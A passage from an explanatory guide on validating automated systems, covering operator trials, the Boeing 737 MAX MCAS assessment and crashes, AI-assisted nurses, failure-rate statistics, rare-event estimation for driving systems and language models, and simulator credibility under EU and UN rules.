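Operators need enough training before a trial that testers can attribute a poor result to the design rather than to the operators' unfamiliarity with the system. But if the training dwells on one alarm, operators will expect that failure in the trial, so GAMA advises against overemphasising a particular failure alert. It also warns that repeated, demanding failure scenarios can tire pilots, reduce their confidence, and teach them responses that would be wrong in the other aircraft they fly.

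Training can also produce habits that don't last. In an experiment on tracking ships, participants first had to use a machine-learning aid to collect a lot of evidence about the ships' movements. When later given a choice, they collected less evidence and used the aid less often than in training, though they still did better than in trials without the aid. A trial held immediately after training might therefore overstate how careful operators will be in their second month. The town could bring a few supervisors back after six weeks and compare their results with those from the first trial.

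Testers should time each step of a supervisor's response, because a count of successes doesn't show why a trial failed. She has to notice an alert, understand it, choose an action and complete it. Suppose she has 20 seconds before a trapped coat becomes dangerous, and typically takes 4 seconds to notice the alert, 9 to understand it and choose an action, and 5 to act. She has 2 seconds to spare. If noticing takes 10 seconds on a busy shift, she is 4 seconds too late, and a louder alert would probably help more than a faster stop button. The slowest responses therefore matter more than the average. Rules for automated cars set comparable times using a reference driver, an assumed human with a fixed reaction time.

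It also helps to test people without the AI first, so that testers can tell later whether the AI helped or the operators were already good at the job. In a simulated maritime task meant to prepare for an AI decision aid, thirty-five participants assessed threats in three scenarios, with the order varied between people so that practice wouldn't favour one scenario. The researchers measured accuracy, the share of real threats participants identified, the share of their warnings that were correct, and how well they understood the situation. Participants also rated their workload and self-confidence.

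### The Boeing 737 MAX simulator tests

The Boeing 737 MAX used conventional automation, but it clearly shows how a simulator trial can produce a reassuring result because of assumptions about people. The fullest account of the trial is *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate aircraft.

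The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that pushed the nose back down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. As first delivered, MCAS worked only in manual flight with the wing flaps retracted. It acted when either of two sensors showed too high an angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading was still high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

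Boeing used an engineering flight simulator to judge how dangerous it would be if MCAS acted when it shouldn't. The testers moved the simulated stabiliser at the rate and for the time that MCAS would. Pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column become heavier and saw the nose drop. Boeing wanted to know how the pilots would respond to the movement, whatever its cause, so the testers didn't simulate a faulty sensor.

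On the real aircraft, a faulty sensor set off MCAS. It also made the captain's control column vibrate, as it does to warn of a stall, and triggered alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differed. Pilots in the simulator experienced the unwanted movement without any of these distractions.

Boeing's assessment relied on assumptions about pilots that it based on FAA guidance and used for all its airplane models. According to the NTSB, these were four of them:

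- Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with normal use of the controls, without a special procedure.
- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- The pilot would act immediately to reduce the heavier control forces, for instance by re-trimming.
- Crews would follow the emergency procedures that they had learned by heart.

On this basis Boeing rated the hazard "major", a level below "hazardous" and "catastrophic" for failures that should be rare and might reduce control or increase the crew's workload. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall at low speed. Pilots repeated the evaluation in a motion simulator, and the rating stayed the same.

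The rating determined how much protection the design needed. Under the FAA's current rule, no single component failure may lead to a catastrophe. If the simulator trials had produced a "catastrophic" rating, that principle would have counted against a design in which one bad sensor could repeatedly push the nose down.

### What happened on the three flights

Flight recorders captured three crews' responses to the fault. The first crew was on a Lion Air flight whose left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The column vibrated throughout. The crew countered several nose-down movements before the captain switched off the electric trim. When he switched it back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he switched it off again. The crew worked through three checklists and landed safely, trimming the aircraft by hand.

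A different crew flew the same aircraft on 29 October 2018, with the same difference between its sensors' readings. MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times in about six minutes. The crew countered each movement with electric trim, but only partly countered the last few. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

In November 2018 the FAA ordered an expanded emergency procedure that told pilots to leave the electric trim switched off for the rest of the flight. Four months later, on 10 March 2019, the left sensor of an Ethiopian Airlines aircraft read about 59 degrees higher than the right, and MCAS pushed the nose down. The crew partly countered the first movement and fully countered the second. They discussed the switches that cut off the electric trim and, judging from the recorded data, then used them. The aircraft remained out of trim, so they had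 to keep pulling on the column. About 32 seconds before impact the recorder registered two short electric trim inputs, which suggests that the trim was on again. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people on board died in the crash.

NTSB investigators found that the three crews' responses differed from each other and from Boeing's assumptions. The investigators relied on preliminary accident reports and acknowledged that training, system design and the pilots' earlier experience can affect a response. The three flights show that Boeing couldn't treat an immediate, correct response as certain, but they are too few to estimate how often crews would have responded correctly, especially since two came to investigators' attention because they crashed. The first crew's landing shows that pilots could control the fault, but even that crew worked out what was wrong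 only after several nose-down movements.

A more complete simulation might have exposed the problem, but it would have needed to reproduce the real cause and all of its effects, with crews who didn't know what to expect. If the crews had known that a stabiliser fault was coming, they might have ignored the other alerts and gone straight to the right procedure.

### What the investigators asked for and what the regulator changed

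In September 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to have Boeing reconsider the MAX's safety assessments with all possible cockpit alerts included, and change the design, procedures or training where necessary. It asked for the same for every other large airliner type certified in the United States, and for the FAA to notify foreign regulators. It also asked the FAA to develop reliable methods for checking assumptions about pilots, and standards for cockpit tools that direct pilots to the most urgent action. Two more recommendations asked the FAA to add these methods and standards to its requirements. Indonesia's final accident report repeated all seven recommendations and added 25 others, according to NTSB chairman Sumwalt's testimony to the US Senate, *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX* (Sumwalt, 2019).

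In November 2020 the FAA approved a modified design and new pilot training, which let US airlines fly the MAX again. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* also describes a law that required the agency to review its guidance on human factors in cockpits. FAA (2021) slides refer to "realistic assumptions" about how long pilots take to respond, and list a new project to review research on response times to alerts. Manufacturers had therefore spent decades assuming that pilots would act immediately, under guidance for which the regulator was only now collecting evidence on timing.

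Other changes concerned disclosure and the choice of pilots. FAA's *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information by Applicants* covers what manufacturers must tell the agency, including how systems that act without a pilot's command can fail. Flying's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations* reports that boards evaluating training for new airliners must now include pilots of varying experience from both US and foreign airlines. Manufacturers also reviewed the recommendations that followed the crashes. GAMA (2023) lists assumptions about crews, response time and representative pilots among the review's twelve main topics, and GAMA's later advice on choosing pilots came from that review.

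The FAA issued a wider rule on safety assessments in August 2024. FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) lists four NTSB recommendations that the rule addresses, none of them among the seven from the MAX report. The rule mainly covers hidden failures and consistent standards across an aircraft's systems. The guidance published with it is more relevant to operator trials. It tells manufacturers to verify that crews will recognise a warning and can reasonably be expected to act in time, and to consider what happens if they respond late or not at all. In complex cases, manufacturers may need to confirm this in a simulator.

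Even so, the guidance says that it isn't currently feasible to calculate the probability of a crew error. If crews can recognise the warnings and the workload isn't excessive, analysts may assume that the crews take the corrective action. In the shuttle example, *r* becomes 1 once specialists judge it high enough. There is a reasonable case for this, because five crews are too few to support a precise figure. However, it relies heavily on the specialists' judgement. The guidance offers two better options for an assumption that nobody can validate: the manufacturer can add safety margin, or show that the conclusion would still hold if the assumption were wrong.

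### Nurses working with AI predictions

Researchers have tested how nurses assess patients with the help of AI predictions. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* reports that when the AI performed poorly, nurses lost strengths they had over the algorithm and did worse on certain tasks. Follow-up analyses suggested that the nurses did not reliably recognise whether a prediction was right.

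The usual explanation for such results is automation bias, a tendency to prefer a machine's recommendation to one's own judgement. Here, the AI seemed to change how the nurses thought about the patient, and the researchers found no sign that they were making less effort or deliberately leaving decisions to it. If so, telling nurses to check the AI's answer may not help much, because they may already believe they are checking it. The change in thinking is less certain than the drop in performance, because how a nurse thinks is harder to observe than whether she spotted an emergency.

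The practical lesson for a trial is to include cases in which the AI is wrong, and to report them separately. Take a hospital whose nurses recognise 80 per cent of emergencies without help. With an AI they recognise 92 per cent when its prediction is right but only 40 per cent when it is wrong. If the AI is right in 90 per cent of cases, the combined figure is

0.9 × 92 + 0.1 × 40 = 86.8 per cent,

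and the hospital has a good reason to buy it. The average hides the fact that nurses now miss three times as many emergencies in the patients the AI gets wrong, 60 per cent instead of 20.

A second hospital with older equipment or different patients might find that the same AI is right only 70 per cent of the time. If its nurses respond in the same way, they will recognise 76.4 per cent of emergencies, fewer than they would without the AI. The AI must be right about 77 per cent of the time for them to do as well with it as without it. The hospital can measure the AI's accuracy on its own past records before buying it, but it needs a trial with its own nurses to find out what they do when the AI is wrong.

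## Choosing scenarios and the number of runs

Before the software-only runs begin, the team must choose which scenarios to run and how many runs without a failure it needs. The team wants to find faults that the developers can repair and to estimate how often the system will fail in use, but one set of scenarios rarely does both well. A set full of emergencies exposes faults quickly, but the shuttle will crash far more often in those scenarios than on the street.

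### Where scenarios come from

| Source | Example for the town's shuttle | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The shuttle must stop for people on crossings, so testers simulate people stepping onto one | Situations that nobody foresaw when writing the requirements |
| Hazard analysis | Engineers ask what follows if a door sensor fails, and simulate a trapped coat | Accidents in which every part works but the behaviour is wrong |
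| Recorded events | Testers recreate last year's near miss between a bus and a cyclist | Events too rare for anyone to have recorded, and those that only a driverless vehicle would cause |
| Random variation | Software varies speeds, distances and weather within set ranges | Rare combinations, and everything outside the ranges |
| Automated search | Software adjusts a pedestrian's timing until the shuttle nearly hits her | Faults far from where the search looked |

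UN Regulation No. 185 requires manufacturers to combine data, expert knowledge and random methods to produce scenarios for normal driving, critical situations and system failures. Foretellix, which sells software for this work, quotes the relevant text in its guide *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*.

Scenarios based on requirements resemble a driving test. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose 14 driving skills, such as turning left across traffic, and tested the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe on them. It passed six. When pedestrians crossed away from a crosswalk, it hit them in 79 per cent of runs. The skills relate to crash types that made up 63.3 per cent of reported crashes in the surrounding Michigan county, so a car could pass them all without being tested on the types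 that made up the other 36.7 per cent.

Hazard analysis starts from what could go wrong. *Cascaded Safety Analysis and Test Scenario Generation Techniques for Autonomous Driving*, a case study of an automated shuttle bus, argues for better scenarios rather than more scenarios, because nobody can test extensively enough on real roads.

Recordings show which speeds and distances occur in real traffic. Liu and colleagues based their test cases on 11,701 recorded examples of cars cutting in. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) selects cases from a very large study of everyday driving, so that the sample resembles normal traffic but still includes high-risk cases. A further limitation of replaying recordings is that other road users repeat their recorded movements unless the simulator lets them react. If the shuttle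 brakes earlier than the recorded bus did, a cyclist behind it who cannot react will ride into it.

The town should test ordinary journeys as well as unusual events, such as children running out from behind lorries. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which over 90 per cent of automated-vehicle crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

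### Coverage of the operating domain

Coverage is the share of listed conditions that the tests include. Suppose the town lists four kinds of weather, three levels of light, five levels of traffic and ten places on the route, which makes 600 combinations. If the shuttle has driven in 540 of them, coverage is 90 per cent.

Then someone points out that every run used an empty shuttle, although a full one takes longer to stop. The town adds three passenger loads to the list, which now has 1,800 combinations, so the same 540 runs cover 30 per cent of it. Even 100 per cent coverage would give no information about conditions missing from the list.

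*Full Coverage Testing Method for Automated Driving System* reports 100 per cent coverage for its method, compared with 84.3 per cent for random sampling and 86.5 per cent for a combination-based one. These percentages refer to a scenario's parameter space, the ranges of speed, distance and other values that define it, so failing to test a pedestrian outside those ranges would not lower any of them.

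Testing every combination soon becomes impossible as the list of conditions grows. Ten conditions with five values each give almost 9.8 million combinations. Testers can cover every pair of values at least once in only a few dozen runs, but they may then miss a fault that appears only when three conditions take particular values together.

Under the UN regulation, the manufacturer must explain the methods, measures and targets it used to decide that coverage was reasonable. An authority can reject a safety case whose tests cover too little. The authority should also ask who wrote the list of test conditions. A simple check is to compare the list with incidents that its authors didn't use. If 6 of the town's last 50 bus accidents involved a condition that isn't on the list, the list needs more work, even if the coverage figure is high.

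### How many clean runs are enough

Let *p* be the probability that the system fails in one run. If the runs are independent, the probability of no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find a 95 per cent upper limit on *p*, set this probability to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, which gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

To show that a failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, a team needs about 300,000 runs without a failure. If the true rate were higher, there would be less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures in that many runs.

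A higher confidence level requires more runs. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) give an upper limit of 5.3 per million for the error rate of a language model that made no mistakes in a million runs. This is higher than the 3 per million that the 3/*n* rule would give because they used a 99 per cent interval.

One failure raises the 95 per cent limit to about 4.7/*n*, so a plan that allows one failure needs about 474,000 runs. The team should choose between these plans before it starts, because adding runs after a failure amounts to a retest.

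The rule can also reject good systems. A shuttle whose true failure rate is 1 in a million, a tenth of the limit, still has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 300,000 runs. A developer who wants to pass reliably needs either a much better system or a test plan with more runs and a few permitted failures.

Passing also doesn't mean that the team has seen every serious failure. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice once in 10 million conversations. The chance that this appears in a test of 1 million is

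1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5 per cent.

A service with 100 million conversations a day would give the advice about ten times a day. At that rate, the testers would need to run about 30 million conversations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

A low rate of road deaths is even harder to demonstrate. Showing a rate below the European Commission's 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour would take 30 million hours without a death. Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver’s test for automated vehicles* (2026) estimates that validating automated vehicles by traditional methods would take decades, or hundreds of millions of miles.

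These numbers hold only if the runs are independent and resemble real use. If a team makes 300,000 runs by slightly varying 3,000 basic scenarios, it may learn little more than it would from 3,000 runs, and 3,000 runs without a failure only support an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate. The count also restarts after each software update.

### Oversampling dangerous cases

Most simulated journeys are uneventful, so testers can save time by running dangerous cases more often than they occur in use. They then have to correct the results for this difference in frequency. This method is called importance sampling.

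Suppose risky cases are 1 per cent of use and fail at 1 in 1,000, while all other cases fail at 1 in a million. The overall rate is

0.01 × 0.001 + 0.99 × 0.000001 ≈ 1.1 in 100,000.

In a million runs drawn at random from real use, testers would expect about 11 failures, ten of them in risky cases. With so few failures, the standard error is about 30 per cent of the estimated failure rate.

Suppose testers take 250,000 of the million runs from the risky cases. They should see about 250 failures there, and perhaps one among the other 750,000 runs. Dividing all failures by all runs would give a rate of 25 in 100,000, which is 23 times too high. To correct for this, they weight each group's failure rate by the group's share of real use. This brings the estimate back to 1.1 in 100,000, with a standard error of about 12 per cent. Random sampling would take 6.4 million runs to reach the same precision.

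When every case has its own probability, the same correction becomes

estimated rate = (1/*n*) Σ *f(z)* × *P(z)*/*Q(z)*,

where *f(z)* is 1 if case *z* fails and 0 if it passes, *P(z)* is the case's probability in real use and *Q(z)* is its probability in the test. If the test makes a near miss a thousand times more common than it is on the street, a crash that follows counts as a thousandth of a crash.

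The testers can't put all their runs into the cases they consider risky, because they may have misjudged which cases are risky. If the 750,000 ordinary runs produce no failures, the 3/*n* rule still allows a failure rate of 0.4 in 100,000 in ordinary cases, which could add that much to the overall figure.

The larger danger is a wrong value for *P*. If risky cases are really 5 per cent of use, the overall rate is

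0.05 × 0.001 + 0.95 × 0.000001 ≈ 5.1 in 100,000,

more than four times the first estimate. With a limit of 2 in 100,000, the system would pass on the assumed share and fail on the true one. More runs can't reveal the mistake, because the share comes from outside the simulation. For a chatbot, a representative sample of real conversations can supply it. Testers should also report each group's failure rate separately, so that anyone who later learns the true share can correct the result without repeating the runs.

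### Rare crashes in a driving simulator

Besides the 14 skills, Liu and colleagues tested Autoware on a simulated route with roundabouts, traffic lights and other cars. The other cars made dangerous moves more often than real drivers do, so the researchers reweighted the results. After about 3,500 laps, they estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, roughly a thousand times the rate of an average human driver.

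The researchers describe the saving in test effort as "orders of magnitude" but give no exact multiple. To check the simulated traffic, they compared crashes among simulated human drivers with five years of records from Michigan. The simulated rate was 2.93 per million miles and the real rate was 3.00, a difference of about 2 per cent. This supports their model of ordinary traffic, but it isn't a margin of error for the Autoware estimate. They also gave Autoware the true positions of the objects around it, so the estimate excludes crashes caused by errors in detecting them.

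Autoware was fairly easy to measure because it crashed about once every 330 miles. Even unmodified traffic would have produced 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles. A car as safe as the average human driver would need about 33 million miles to crash 100 times. Oversampling matters most for a car that safe, and a result for one would demonstrate the method more convincingly.

The simulated traffic also exposed faults that a list of scenarios could easily have missed. In one small roundabout, Autoware planned a new path around a car that had edged in, then got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in particular relative positions. The developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it.

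### Rare errors in language models

Kim and colleagues applied the same idea to three small language models and simple maths problems. They wrote each problem as a template and varied its names and numbers to produce about 100,000 versions. They took a model's answer to be the one it gave most often over several attempts.

Mistakes clustered around particular values. In one template about juggling balls, 82 per cent of the errors by the model gpt-oss-20b came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. The researchers' software learned which values caused errors and tested them more often, while still testing some ordinary versions. It then reweighted the results with the formula above.

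In the best case, this method needed 156 times fewer runs than random testing for an equally precise result. In most cases it cut the number of runs by more than half, and most standard errors were around 1 per cent of the estimated rate. The best case depended on taking the model's most common answer out of 16, which removed many random errors and left the systematic ones. With four answers, the method saved almost no runs on the same model and template. The saving was also small on a template where the model failed 2.6 per cent of the time, because its errors were more spread out.

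The researchers knew *P* exactly because they had decided that every version was equally likely, but nobody knows how likely each question is to be put to a chatbot next year.

Other researchers fix the question and estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then reweighted the results to estimate the original model's rate. Their method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate rates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that rate, 500 direct samples would probably include no harmful answers.

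Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) later reported less favourable results for the method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. On three categories of harmful request, with 1,024 samples each, its errors were 31, 44 and 129 per cent. Their own method, which devotes more effort to half-written answers that seem to be heading towards harm, had errors of 14 to 26 per cent. However, they were testing a rival method, and their reference values were uncertain. In the category with the 129 per cent error, the reference value was based on only about 25 harmful answers, which makes it uncertain by some 20 per cent.

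The wording of a question can matter much more than these errors. Angell and colleagues asked the model Phi-4 how to spread xenophobic attitudes, and estimated the chance of a harmful answer at about one in a million. When they reworded the question without trying to trick the model, the chance rose to 19 per cent. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk across all the ways people might ask.

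### When a search can't estimate frequency

Automated search uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next one. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) describes a search for several separate danger zones within an operating domain. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a method that forecasts where a driving system is likely to misbehave and concentrates tests there. Those tests had a failure rate 129 per cent higher than that of random testing and 38 per cent higher than that of a competing method.

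These are good results for finding faults, but a search's failure rate doesn't measure how often the vehicle would fail on the road. Suppose a search makes 2,000 runs with the town's shuttle and finds 40 crashes. All 40 might involve a cyclist who comes out from behind a parked lorry at between 19 and 20 km/h. The 2 per cent crash rate would then show how well the search concentrated its runs on that situation. To estimate the risk to the public, the town would need to know how often such cyclists appear.

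The town also can't use the 3/*n* rule when a search finds no failures, because the runs weren't independent samples of real use and the search may have used most of them on the wrong scenarios.

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises the Carla Leaderboard, a public ranking of driving systems, for adding up failures from ordinary and critical tests without explaining how the mix of tests relates to real traffic. A system could improve its score by handling a situation that hardly ever occurs.

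A search can estimate how often failures occur if it gives every possible failure some chance of appearing and tracks how far it departs from real use. Kim's team met these conditions by including ordinary cases and reweighting the results. Another approach divides a rare failure into a series of more likely steps. If one prompt in ten produces a long answer, one in ten of those produces a very long one, and so on for five steps, the final event has a probability of 1 in 100,000. Each step is common enough to measure with a modest number of runs.

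In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used such steps with as few as 200 test prompts to study models that produce excessively long or repetitive answers. They generated the prompts artificially from another model's vocabulary. Developers can use the resulting probabilities to compare models under the same conditions, but the researchers warn against reading them as rates in real use.

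A method designed to estimate how often a failure occurs can still return zero because it never found the failure. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that searches over possible inputs often return zero for the rarest events. They also found that the best method depended on how bad it was to miss a danger compared with raising a false alarm. When missing a danger was much worse, as it usually is in decisions about whether a system is safe to deploy, a method that tended to overestimate did better.

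The town can use both approaches if it keeps the results separate. It should report the crashes found by the search to the developers, then estimate the shuttle's failure rate from a separate set of runs. After every update, the town should rerun each scenario that exposed a fault the developers have since repaired. Those scenarios shouldn't count towards the 300,000 clean runs, because the developers have already seen them.

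## Checking the simulator against reality

The town's 300,000 clean runs are weak evidence about the real shuttle if the simulated one brakes better. Before relying on them, the team has to find out how closely the simulator matches the shuttle's behavior on the street, and under which conditions. The order of the checks matters because an error in the code can look like an error in the brakes, and errors in two parts can cancel out.

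### Intended use and code

The team starts by writing down the decision that the simulator will inform, in enough detail to show what it has to model accurately. "Testing the shuttle" is too vague. To estimate how often the shuttle hits a pedestrian on the town route, in daylight, at up to 40 km/h, the simulator has to accurately model how far away the cameras detect a person, how soon the brakes respond and how quickly the shuttle slows, but it probably doesn't need to model the heating.

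The intended use also determines how much error the team can accept. If the simulated shuttle always stops half a metre too soon, a comparison of two routes may still be correct, but a simulated near miss of 30 centimetres would be a collision on the street. The team should set this tolerance before it compares any results, for the same reason it writes down its pass marks beforehand.

The next step is to check the code. Suppose the shuttle slows at 4 m/s² on wet cobbles. From 30 km/h, the textbook formula *v*²/(2*β*) gives a braking distance of 8.7 metres. A simple simulator that moves the shuttle forward every 0.1 seconds, using its speed at the start of each step, gives 9.1 metres. With steps of 0.05 seconds, it gives 8.9 metres. The error halves when the step halves, so the team knows the step size causes it and can choose a smaller step. The European Commission asks manufacturers for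 checks of this kind, estimates of rounding and similar errors, and a search for input combinations that make the simulator unstable or unrealistic.

### Components, then the whole vehicle

The team should compare each component with reality before it compares the complete simulator, because errors in different components can cancel out. Suppose the simulated cameras detect pedestrians 3 metres too late, while the simulated brakes stop the shuttle 3 metres too soon from 30 km/h. A test of the whole vehicle at that speed would show perfect agreement. At 40 km/h, the camera error is still 3 metres, but the braking error grows to 5.3 metres because braking distance rises with the square of the speed. The simulated shuttle now stops 2.3 metres earlier than the real one, so some of its runs without a collision would end in one in reality.

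To check the simulated cameras, the team can film a street, build the same street in the simulator and run the detection software on both sets of images. If the software finds 96 per cent of pedestrians in the simulated images and 88 per cent in the real ones, the simulated images are too easy. To check the simulated brakes, the team can record speed and position during real stops and compare them with simulated stops. The team also needs to check how simulated pedestrians behave, since real people may step back from the kerb when a driverless vehicle approaches. Similarly, a company testing a customer-service agent needs to compare its simulated refund tool with the real one.

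Simulator suppliers do some of this checking themselves. In *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, London describes how his employer, the simulator company rFpro, compared its camera model with theoretical and experimental data, and its fog, lighting and cloud models with theory. Comparison with theory is closer to verification than to validation, so a town with foggy mornings would still want to check the fog model against footage of real fog.

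Accurate component models can still produce wrong results when they are connected. The camera model and the brake model may both be accurate, but the simulator may pass messages between them instantly, which the vehicle's own computers can't do. Engineers look for such faults by replacing simulated parts with real ones. In a software-in-the-loop test, the driving software runs on an ordinary computer. A hardware-in-the-loop test uses the vehicle's final electronics, connected to simulated surroundings. In that test, the shuttle might start to brake 0.2 seconds later than it did in the software-only runs. In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, the real vehicle drives on a track or a test bed while reacting to simulated traffic.

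### Uncertainty and the tested range

Measurements vary, so using a single figure for braking or delay hides some of the risk. Suppose measured deceleration on wet cobbles ranges from 3.5 to 4.5 m/s², and the brakes take between 0.3 and 0.5 seconds to respond. With the middle values, the shuttle needs 12 metres to stop from 30 km/h. The best combination gives 10.2 metres and the worst 14.1 metres. If a pedestrian steps out 13 metres ahead, the simulated shuttle stops in time with the middle values but hits the pedestrian with the worst ones.

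The team can draw both values at random for each run, using the spread it measured, and see how the collision rate varies. It should also change one input at a time to learn which affect the rate most. If the response delay has more effect than the tyre pressure, the team should spend its next afternoon of measurements on the delay.

Extra measurements reduce some kinds of uncertainty but not others. After fifty stops the team will know the average grip of the cobbles better than after five, but the grip on any given day will still depend on rain and fallen leaves. The European Commission asks manufacturers to separate these two kinds where they can. It also asks them to quantify the uncertainty that comes from the simulator's design, for instance by running two different tyre models and comparing the results. If the result remains uncertain, the manufacturer has to add a safety margin. For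 example, the town might require the simulated shuttle to stop at least 2 metres short of a pedestrian.

Finally, the team limits its claim to the conditions in which it compared the simulator with reality. If it measured braking on dry and wet roads between 10 and 30 km/h, it can reasonably trust a simulated stop at 22 km/h in the wet, but it has little reason to trust one at 40 km/h in snow, even though the software will produce a result. Any part of the operating domain outside the measured range needs more measurements or other evidence, such as trials on a closed site.

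The European rules are less clear on this point. They require the manufacturer to list its validation scenarios with their limits, and they treat the outcome of the assessment as an "envelope" for using the tool. But the manufacturer is also expected to choose scenarios that ensure the simulator will perform the same way outside the validated scope. An assessor could reasonably accept simulator results for speeds between two measured ones but reject them for speeds above the highest measured.

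### What European manufacturers document

The European approval rules for fully automated vehicles ask whether a simulator can do its job, how accurate it is, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the vehicle and its operating domain. The manufacturer answers in a "simulation handbook", which it has to maintain for as long as it uses the simulator. According to the European Commission, the documentation has to cover, among other things:

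- the purpose of the tests, the modelling assumptions and the limitations that follow from them
- the data used for validation, and how the manufacturer adjusted the simulator to fit its data
- the checks on the code, and the inputs that affect the results most
- the measures of agreement with reality, the required threshold and the results
- the remaining uncertainty
- the version of the simulator behind each result

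The manufacturer has to keep every version of the simulator that produced data for certification. Suppose an engineer corrects the simulated tyres in May and the manufacturer submits 300,000 runs in June. Unless the manufacturer can show which runs used the old tyres, the authority can't tell how many are still valid. The manufacturer also has to be able to repeat a run exactly, even when the simulator normally varies the traffic at random.

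Not every tool needs the full assessment. The scrutiny a tool needs depends on how badly its errors could hurt people and on how much its results influence the driving system. A program that charts the results needs less scrutiny than the brake model.

The manufacturer sets the threshold for agreement and has to justify it. This makes sense because half a metre can be a small error on a motorway but a large one at a bus stop. As with pass marks, the authority should ask for the threshold before the comparison begins.

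The rules also cover the people who validate and use the simulator. The authority "may not substitute its judgment" on their expertise "with that of the manufacturer". Read literally, this stops the authority from deferring to the manufacturer. But the drafters may have meant that the authority can't overrule the manufacturer, because the preceding sentence in the rules bases the decision on the manufacturer's own demonstration. An assessor who doubts a team's competence would need to know which reading applies.

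### When the authority tests for itself

The approval authority must assess the manufacturer's documents, and it "may" carry out physical tests of the complete simulator. It can also audit the manufacturer later by reviewing documents, running physical tests or both. The credibility rules don't set an interval for repeating those tests, and they let a manufacturer reuse results from earlier assessments.

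The EU's general law on vehicle approval, *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), is firmer about the comparison. A manufacturer that wants to replace a physical test with a calculation must have its model compared with a physical test. The regulation also requires proof that the results are comparable and a validation report to the authority. For automated driving, the manufacturer also has to compare its simulator with reality, but an authority could approve the system without seeing an independent test of the simulator's predictions.

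The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March and left the credibility principles unchanged. It added requirements for automated parking, where the authority sets the pass/fail criteria and can ask for extra scenarios. In one required test, the smallest person or object the vehicle must detect is placed within a metre of the top or bottom of a ramp, where the slope might impair the sensors' view. A simulator validated only on flat ground could miss that problem.

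A sensible authority would repeat some physical tests after any change that could affect how closely the simulator matches reality, such as different brake pads, a new camera or a new sensor model. It would also repeat them if vehicles on the road began to behave differently from the simulated ones. For example, if salt and scratches over the winter make the shuttle's cameras detect cyclists 5 metres later, the previous summer's comparison no longer applies to the fleet.

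### UN Regulation No. 185 and its companion

Under the UN rules, the authority judges simulation together with track and road tests. Foretellix quotes a requirement that their combined coverage be enough to support the claims in the safety case. Assessors also examine whether the tests are consistent and relevant. If the town supplier's simulator represents ice badly, the supplier could therefore use closed-site trials to cover ice, but it would have to explain the gap and show that the trials fill it.

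The assessor can run confirmatory tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs, guidance the European Commission proposed in April 2026 would let the assessor run them in simulation, provided they stay within the simulator's scope and capability. Simulated tests are cheap and can reveal that a manufacturer misreported its results. However, if the assessor uses the manufacturer's own simulator, any error in the simulated brakes will recur and the original result will seem to be confirmed, so at least some of the tests should use a real vehicle.

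GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) also proposes a procedure for when a confirmatory test seems to show a fault. The assessor gives the results to the manufacturer, which runs the same test. If the manufacturer gets a consistent result, it has to develop a remedy and provide evidence to the assessor. If not, the two sides discuss the difference and agree on what to do next. Repeating the test protects a manufacturer from an assessor's mistake. But a fault that appears in one run out of twenty will probably not appear in a single repeat, so a clean second run is weak evidence that the fault doesn't exist. The two sides should agree on the number of repeats before the manufacturer starts.

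The UN forum also drafted a companion global technical regulation suited to countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. A June 2026 proposal to amend it, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. Sidley notes that authorities could ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests. The draft also requires manufacturers to explain discrepancies between simulated and real results, as London describes. The quality of the simulation has to be proportionate to the risk, but the draft sets no minimum level of realism.

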